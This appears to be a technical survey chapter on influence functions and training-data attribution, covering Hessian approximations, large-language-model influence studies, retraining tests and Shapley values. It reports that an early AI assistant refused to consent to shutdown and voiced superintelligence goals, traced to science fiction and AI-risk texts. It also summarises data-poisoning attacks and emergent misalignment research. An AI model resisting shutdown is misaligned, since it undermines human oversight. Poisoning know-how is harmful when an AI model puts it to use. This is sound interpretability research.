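The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². The Hessian of this loss is 1. The gradient for the observation 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence of that observation on the mean is 6, which agrees with Hampel's "x minus the mean". Deleting 10 removes a weight of ¼, so the predicted shift in the mean is −¼ × 6 = −1.5. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

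The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of all four observations. Without the 10, only three quarters of that curvature remains, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is exactly −2. Cook's formula for regression includes this correction. In a dataset of a million numbers, the correction would change the answer by about one part in a million.

Using the predicted change in the estimate to predict the change in an output can add a further error. Suppose the output is the loss on a new observation, 5. Its gradient at θ = 4 is −1, so the predicted change is −1 × −1.5 = 1.5. The loss actually rises from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4, because it grows faster the further the estimate moves from 5.

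The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change in an example's weight is small. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and flat directions leave the Hessian without an inverse. In the two-parameter network y = a·b·x, for example, the loss depends only on the product a·b, so it doesn't determine how far a and b would each move if an example gained weight.

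The effect on the network's output can still have a definite value. Suppose that network has learned from one example with input 1 and output 1, and we add a second example with input 1 and output 3, with weight ε. The best value of the product ab then moves from 1 to about 1 + 2ε, whatever the individual values of a and b. The effect is definite because no example's gradient has a component along the flat direction. In a large network, a direction can be flat for the training data but still affect the output for a new input, and then the formula divides by zero.

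Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network (2,616 parameters) that had not converged. Predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86, though the method worked less well on larger networks.

They also used the method to debug a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They had deliberately removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

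An attacker can use the same derivatives. Koh and Liang used them to alter training images of dogs and fish in the directions that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image, keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing ten flipped all but one.

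### Working without the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 52 billion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the computation required to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix because the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with the gradient of the output, which is a single vector. Researchers can then score each training example by taking the dot product of this vector and that example's gradient.

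The Hessian must also be replaced with something invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, G + λI. The matrix G is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. It therefore leaves out part of the curvature, but it never has negative curvature for the usual losses. The damping term λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction.

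Damping makes the inverse exist, but the result depends on λ. With λ = 0.01, the contribution of a direction with curvature 4 is divided by 4.01 instead of 4, which hardly changes it. The contribution of a flat direction is divided by 0.01, so halving λ would double it. If λ is far larger than all the curvatures, the method reduces to taking the dot product of the two gradients and loses the information in the Hessian.

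These substitutions also change the estimand. According to earlier work by Bae and others, which Grosse and colleagues adopt, the damped formula approximates the solution to a different problem, called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and changes the weight of one example, with penalties for altering the network's outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. This problem has a sensible answer even if the network has not converged, but it describes a small adjustment to a finished model rather than the effect of retraining without the example, which was the original question.

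One way to compute the product with the inverse is an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. To multiply a vector v by (G + λI)⁻¹, it starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI))rⱼ₋₁,

using an estimate of G from a random batch of data at each step. The result, multiplied by α, approaches the answer. With a single parameter, a damped curvature of 4, v = 1 and α = 0.2, the sequence runs 1, 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and approaches 1.25. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.25, which is 1/4. If another direction has a damped curvature of only 0.01, each step removes just 0.2% of the remaining error there, and getting within 1% takes about 2,300 steps. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and the whole procedure has to start again for every new output.

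EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, instead builds an approximation to G that is easy to invert. It treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is aⱼsᵢ, where aⱼ is the input activation and sᵢ is the gradient at the output. G therefore contains averages of products such as aⱼaₗsᵢsₖ. The approximation replaces each of these with the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of sᵢsₖ, as if activations and gradients were independent. It stores three things:

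| Part | What it holds | Size for 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | How strongly each pair of input activations occurs together | 1 million entries |
| S | How strongly each pair of output gradients occurs together | 16 million entries |
| Λ | The measured curvature along each direction formed by combining an eigenvector of A with one of S | 4 million entries |

The full matrix for this layer would have 16 trillion entries. The older K-FAC method uses only A and S, and estimates the curvature in each combined direction by multiplying their eigenvalues. EK-FAC measures that curvature from the data, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. To apply the damped inverse, a program rewrites the vector in terms of these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. Researchers fit the three parts once per model and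 can then use them for any number of outputs.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives error bounds for both algorithms and concludes that EK-FAC's error is much smaller for large models. The bound for EK-FAC assumes that the approximate and true matrices have the same eigenvectors. If they did, the measured curvatures would be correct apart from sampling noise. In practice the eigenvectors differ, partly because EK-FAC ignores all interactions between layers, so the bound leaves out the main source of error.

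### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks in earlier work on influence functions had about 300 million. For a given prompt and completion, they searched for training sequences that would make the completion more probable. They measured influence only through the parameters in the MLP blocks.

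EK-FAC does not reduce the computation needed to obtain training gradients. Scoring a sequence requires its gradient, and computing gradients for the entire training corpus would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore scored only part of the corpus, which they selected in two ways. The first used TF-IDF, a standard search technique, to find the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little computation, but it misses texts that influenced the model by expressing a similar idea in different words. The second scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens and used each gradient for many queries at once. They compressed the query gradients to fit hundreds in memory, with negligible effect on the scores. Even this scan covered only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences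 with more influence than those they found.

Grosse and colleagues checked their influence estimates against direct solutions of the proximal Bregman problem for 500 training examples, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They did this on several small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were many queries, and both were more accurate than multiplying gradients. The comparison supports the approximation of the inverse Hessian, but they left open how well the proximal Bregman problem matches real training.

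The most consistent finding was that influence became more abstract as models grew. The table gives examples of highly influential texts for the smallest and largest models.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down | A report on coalition politics containing the words "continue existing" | A story in which the spaceship computer Hal talks with its crew before they part |
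| A plan to make paperclips, written as a superintelligent agent | The word "paper" repeated over and over | A discussion of machines that might conceal their abilities from people |
| A word problem about selling hair clips | A legal document about clips on an elevator | An explanation that works out the average number of friends in a group |
| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band the answer mentions | Satire about border walls between neighbouring villages |

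Influence across languages also increased with model size. The researchers took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. This influence was negligible in the smallest model.

For these comparisons, Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether the scores were errors or real effects. The method can also give poor results on smaller models. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), neither EK-FAC nor a Bayesian alternative worked well on Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with 400 candidate texts. Repeating the EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes changed the results.

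For most of the behaviour studied, influence was spread across many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. No sequence scored above 1 in any of the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted for the largest model. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. But when the query was a famous quotation, the top sequences contained the quotation itself, so the method could detect clear cases of memorisation.

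Word order affected influence much more than the researchers expected. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different sentences influenced a model's ability to complete that statement. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. If the name came first, influence fell sharply, and removing the rest of the sentence did not reduce it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the model had apparently learned nothing about the presidency. In one translation example, putting Mandarin before English cut the influence on an English-to-Mandarin query from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

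Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer mainly uses its lower layers to represent the words it has read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. If so, learning about "George Washington" as an input would not directly change how the model predicts the name as an output. They add that full training might link the name-first and name-last orders through nonlinear changes that influence functions cannot capture.

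The shutdown and paperclip queries bear most directly on alignment. In each, an early version of Anthropic's assistant had talked like a misaligned AI, for example by declining to consent to shutdown. In the largest model, the most influential sequences for the shutdown query were mostly science fiction about AIs with humanlike feelings, often including a wish to survive. For the paperclip query, and for another in which the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent, almost all were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating such texts rather than reasoning that shutdown would interfere with its goals.

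They call this weak evidence against planning, since planning ability might come from so many examples that none stands out. Influence scores could also miss planning if it develops through several layers changing together, because the Gauss–Newton matrix treats the network as linear and, they say, cannot represent such learning. The queries came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores describe smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores can therefore suggest where a response first became available to a model, but not why the finished assistant chose it.

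### Fine-tuned models and recent uses

Anthropic wrote in *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of this work, that it was even more excited about extending the method to fine-tuning, because alignment training happens there. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) had already derived a way to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data, but its language-processing experiments used only models whose pretrained part stayed fixed while a small classifier was trained on top. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to models in which fine-tuning changes all the parameters.

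A pretraining example first shifts the pretrained parameters, and this shift then changes where fine-tuning ends up. The formula therefore contains two inverse Hessians. Leaving out constant factors and the sign, the influence of a pretraining example z on an output m is

∇m(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt),

where "pt" stands for pretraining and "ft" for fine-tuning. The constant α comes from a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. The derivation needs a link of this kind, because if fine-tuning had a single best solution and always reached it, the result would not depend on the starting point, and pretraining would have no influence at all. Actual fine-tuning did not include the penalty. Bao and colleagues justify adding it afterwards by showing that, in two pairs of models, fine-tuning moved the parameters by at most 8% of their overall size.

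Bao and colleagues tested the method by asking BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model, factual questions and checking whether sentences stating the answers received high scores. With little damping, the two-stage formula found these sentences more often than the single-stage one or simple word matching, though it was far from perfect. With more damping, its advantage over multiplying gradients became small. In another example, a model called dolly-v2-3b said that fortune cookies came from China. The article that the method ranked as most influential was on the same topic but contradicted the answer, saying that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that a similar cookie was made in Japan in the nineteenth century. They had also preselected candidate articles for their similarity to the query, so a relevant result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

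Other researchers have used influence functions to study harmful behaviour. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), a test of how models respond to socially harmful requests, used EK-FAC to trace harmful completions to training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. Training on examples with high influence scores produced more misalignment and training on low-scoring examples produced less, so the scores identified data that changed the behaviour.

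The reason for the differences remained unclear. The most influential examples varied between models. Wrong and assertive advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting data by those qualities worked less well than selecting it by influence. A developer could therefore use the scores to filter a dataset for a particular model without learning what to avoid when writing the next dataset.

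*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) investigates rewriting influential examples instead of weighting them up or down. Koh and Liang had already given a first-order formula for the effect of rewriting an example, which uses the difference between the gradients of the new and old versions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how well they help developers make pretraining decisions. It also warns that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next.

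Influence functions have also been applied to questions from linguistics. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses them to study how language models generalise grammar. Checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

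## How well influence estimates predict retraining in deep networks

Researchers check an influence score by removing the example, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in its output with the predicted change. The two changes agree closely for linear models and others with a convex loss, but they often disagree in deep networks. Training a deep network rarely reaches the exact minimum that the derivation assumes, and the Hessian has no inverse without damping. Initial weights and data order also vary randomly between runs, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and the effect of removing an example varies from run to run.

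### Early retraining tests

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the method on networks of increasing size. The first had one hidden layer of five neurons and was trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. It was small enough for them to invert the exact Hessian. After 60,000 training steps, they removed one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the finished parameters.

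The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects is 1 if they put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, and even with damping the correlation was only 0.51. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Using an approximate inverse instead of the exact one made little difference, so most of the error came from the formula itself.

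Agreement was worse in larger networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network that Koh and Liang had used and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Both figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. In the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low influence scores. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation for one 13-layer network was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

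On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining test was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes over the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments, including the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence estimates.

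### The proximal Bregman response function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts to find out where it comes from.

| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original random weights, and continuing from the trained network |
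| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, and continuing with a penalty for moving the parameters, which is what damping amounts to |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing on the original loss, and continuing on a loss that the trained network already minimises |
| Linearisation error | The exact solution of that last problem, and a first-order approximation to it |
| Solver error | The exact first-order approximation, and the number an algorithm such as LiSSA returns |

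"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, and measures each on networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. In each setting, 20 random training examples were deleted, one at a time. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The influence formula was therefore a good approximation to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Grosse and colleagues later adopted, but not to the effect of retraining.

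In symbols, if θˢ is the trained network's parameters and f(θ, x) its output on input x, the PBRF for removing an example z is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and ε = 1/N for a full deletion. The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises movement of the parameters.

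The penalty Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This penalty is never negative, and it is zero when the output is unchanged. For the usual losses, minimising it amounts to training the network on its own current predictions instead of the true labels. Barez and colleagues explain that both penalties are zero at θˢ, so the trained network is an exact minimum when ε = 0, even if its training stopped early. With damping, the problem therefore meets the conditions that ordinary training violates, and the derivative of its solution at ε = 0 is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as the exact influence for a different object.

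A small example shows why the non-convergence gap matters. Suppose a model is estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops at 3 before reaching the correct value of 4. If we delete the 10 and continue training, the estimate falls by 1, to 2. That fall combines the effect of deletion with the effect of longer training. With all four numbers, the estimate would have risen to 4, so deletion alone lowers it by 2. The PBRF without damping leaves out the extra training and gives a fall of 2.33. This is more than 2 because the 10 is further from 3 than from 4, so removing it has a larger effect. The influence formula, which is first-order, gives a fall of 1.75.

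On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of changes in test loss with the results of retraining and with the PBRF. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
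| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The values in the retraining columns are noisy because there were so few deletions, but none shows reliable agreement. Influence estimates match the PBRF much better, though LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52.

How useful the PBRF is to a safety researcher depends on the decision they face. It roughly describes the adjustment a developer would make to cancel the effect of a few poisoned documents on a finished model. Bae and colleagues also found that it can identify mislabelled examples. But many safety questions are about a different training history, such as whether an assistant would still object to being shut down if its developers had removed stories about rebellious AIs before pretraining. The PBRF starts from the finished network and penalises changes to its predictions on all the training data, including other stories that taught the same behaviour,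 so it doesn't describe a run in which the behaviour never developed. Developers would also remove thousands of such stories, and the linearisation error rises sharply as more examples are removed.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Retraining also gives different results from run to run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, an attribution method should predict how removing an example changes the distribution, not which model the next run will produce.

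Removing a training example can change the distribution of a model's predictions across training runs without changing their average much. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A method that estimates only average effects would miss that increase in variation.

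This view also suggests that retraining tests may fail because random variation between runs hides the effect of removing a document. Suppose a model's loss on some question varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a document raises the average loss by 0.001. To detect that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 20,000 runs each with and without the document. Comparing one run of each would show almost nothing but noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the test of removing one example is "not broken, just noisy", and show that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well.

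They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. Suppose one example has slightly less weight throughout training, and let r be the resulting change in the parameters per unit of weight removed. With full-batch gradient descent and step size η, each step updates r to

r − ηHr + ηg,

where H is the current Hessian and g is the example's gradient. The term ηg comes from the example's reduced pull, and the term −ηHr from the rest of the loss, which draws the parameters back towards a minimum. The two terms balance when Hr = g, so r settles at H⁻¹g, the influence formula. Apart from damping, this is the same iteration as LiSSA. The argument needs a local minimum, but the loss can have many of them.

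Training doesn't pull the parameters back along a flat direction, so r in that direction depends on the whole history of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that r converges to the influence formula plus a remainder in the flat directions. They assume that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough, and that the example's own gradient has no component in the flat directions at that minimum. If training ends at a saddle point instead, r can grow without limit.

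A second theorem models the final parameters with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives higher probability to parameters with lower loss. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss parameters, shifting each sampled model by its influence function becomes, to first order, the best way to turn samples from the original distribution into samples from the distribution for the changed training data.

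In a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the influence formula and the exact derivative through training reached about 0.9 late in the run. The remainder in the flat directions had almost no effect on the outputs. These results help explain why influence functions can work on singular models. But developers usually stop training large language models well before the loss reaches a minimum, and neither theorem covers the damped EK-FAC scores that researchers compute for these models.

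### Influence compared with keyword search

Retraining a large language model for every test is too expensive, so researchers often check instead whether the training texts with high influence scores are relevant to the output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. Their method, TrackStar, corrects each passage's gradient for curvature, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers and scales it to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with the query's.

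"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar, a gradient-based influence method, with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For 5,415 factual queries, BM25 found a passage supporting the answer in its top ten 84.5% of the time, and TrackStar did so 51.5% of the time. Training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's. Passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. This test favours gradient methods, though, because a training step follows the same kind of gradient that TrackStar uses to choose passages.

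Some of TrackStar's results suggest that the model was guessing. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a professor also named Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and Chang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on an association between names and nationalities. Other results were irrelevant. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, for example, described a podcast about comics and video games.

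The number of candidate texts also matters. On a measure of how high the first supporting passage ranks, TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences.

### A test with filtered training data

In these comparisons, nobody knew which passages had taught the model a given fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test in which this was partly known. They chose a target, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that target. They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference for those queries. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

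Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 architectures on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared three ways of handling curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the layer-by-layer approximation that EK-FAC builds on. The table gives the best result among the three for models trained on the largest corpora.

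| Target | Share of the top ten containing the target | BM25 on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | up to 86% | Lower |
| Question structure ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives ("hurt himself") | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from public-domain and openly licensed texts | up to 35% | Lower |
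| Facts, from Wikipedia | up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25, a keyword search, scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in each pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so it finds sentences containing that word.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were partly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested such sentences by retraining. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The percentages in the table therefore understate how many useful examples the methods found, but nobody retrained models to check each partly relevant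 sentence in Sindlinger and colleagues' lists.

The factual results are weaker evidence. Removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts from the openly licensed texts and 261 from Wikipedia were learned with those sentences and not without them. Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one part of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, including some already counted in those two groups. Scaling gradients to length 1 gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

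For reflexives and for words that need a negative, the methods also needed the incorrect sentence for comparison, because ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably find the pattern. A researcher investigating an unexpected answer may not know what to compare it with. The study used small models and a single random seed, so its percentages may not hold for larger models.

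### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the inverse Hessian. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on how much weight each example has. It then calculates the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to the example weights. This derivative is the influence function for one training run, and it doesn't require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible.

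The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters. At each step, the program reloads the network's state and the batch of data, records how each example's weight in that step affected the output, and carries the gradient back one step. An example's score is the sum of these effects over all steps. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, a single set of scores is enough to predict the effect of removing any group of examples.

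Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated the predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many examples at once to make the effects larger. Researchers remove a random subset, often 1% of the data, retrain, and record the model's output. They repeat this with many subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. When 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, where the best existing method scored about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than chance. These scores fell when more data was removed, because the prediction is only first-order. The tests favoured MAGIC because they measured changes in one particular run, and methods such as EK-FAC do not model the path that training took.

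Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so MAGIC is more practical for a few important outputs than for thousands. It also requires the training procedure to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to start attribution after the first few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data.

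### From 100 steps to a full training run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single-step facts, verbal procedures and code. The data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. Lee and colleagues kept 200 problems of the second kind for testing.

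MAGIC failed on the full run of the smaller model. As it worked backwards through the 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, beyond the range of single-precision arithmetic, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

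The method worked well over short periods. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints, trained for 100 steps from each and estimated influence over only those steps. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the other, where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. With the smaller model and smaller batches, the median ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps but fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Lee and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of training length from that of batch size.

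The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which takes much less compute, had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same kind of test. Its rankings did not predict the results of retraining, even though they looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful.

Even accurate rankings applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data were much more stable. Worked examples and single-step facts appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. A high score for one block is therefore weak evidence that its type of data is useful overall.

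To measure that usefulness directly, they deleted each type of arithmetic data and continued training for much longer, with three random seeds:

| Data removed | Average test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single-step facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

The order of the four types matched their ranking by frequency among the most helpful blocks, although a random order would match one time in 24. Worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have removed practice with the format as well as with arithmetic.

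### What a list of influential examples can show

If science fiction ranks highest in estimated influence on an assistant's refusal to shut down, it is worth testing whether those texts caused the refusal. The ranking supports the claim that training the finished model on those texts would shift its parameters in a similar direction to training it on the refusal. It doesn't establish that the assistant would have accepted shutdown without those texts in pretraining, because Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the model without them.

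The exact ranking of training examples by estimated influence deserves little weight unless someone has tested it. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculated how far TRAK scores for an image classifier could change if the training data shifted slightly. With an ordinary measure of distance between datasets, they could not guarantee the order of any pair of examples. With a measure adapted to the network's features, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of pairs. These guarantees cover only the stability of the scores, and stable scores can still fail to predict the results of retraining.

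A developer also can't rule out a text's influence just because the text is missing from the list. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn very common facts early in training, after which the texts that taught them produce only small gradients in the finished model. The search may also have covered only part of the corpus.

Influence scores are more useful when people can easily check the results. Li and colleagues ranked training images by self-influence, which measures how unusual an example is to the model. It corresponds to the weight of a row's predictor values in Cook's regression diagnostics. Checking the top 20% of images uncovered 94.1% of the wrong labels. A person can confirm a wrong label by looking at the image, but to confirm that a type of text caused a behaviour, a developer has to remove that type, retrain with several random seeds, and compare the results with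 those from removing the same amount of text at random.

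## Shapley values for crediting input features and training data

Suppose a training set contains two identical examples, and either one is enough to teach the model a fact. Deleting just one has no effect, so neither example gets any credit from methods that measure the effect of single deletions, or from influence functions, which estimate that effect with less computation. But if both were deleted, the model would not learn the fact. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures what each example adds to many different subsets of the data, and gives each of the two half the credit.

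### Dividing what a coalition earns

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its joint earnings when its members contribute unequally. A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v, which gives the amount that each subset of players, or coalition, could earn on its own. The empty coalition earns 0. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the coalition's earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S arrives before player i gives

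φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i.

For the two identical examples A and B, v is 1 for A alone, for B alone and for both together. If A arrives first, it receives 1 and B receives 0. If B arrives first, the amounts are reversed, so each receives ½ on average.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players. Alone, the players earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The players can join in six different orders. Player 1 adds 7 in four of them and 2 in the two where it joins last, so its Shapley value is the average, 5⅓. The other two players' values are 8⅓ and 11⅓, and the three values add up to 25.

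Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to what the full group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

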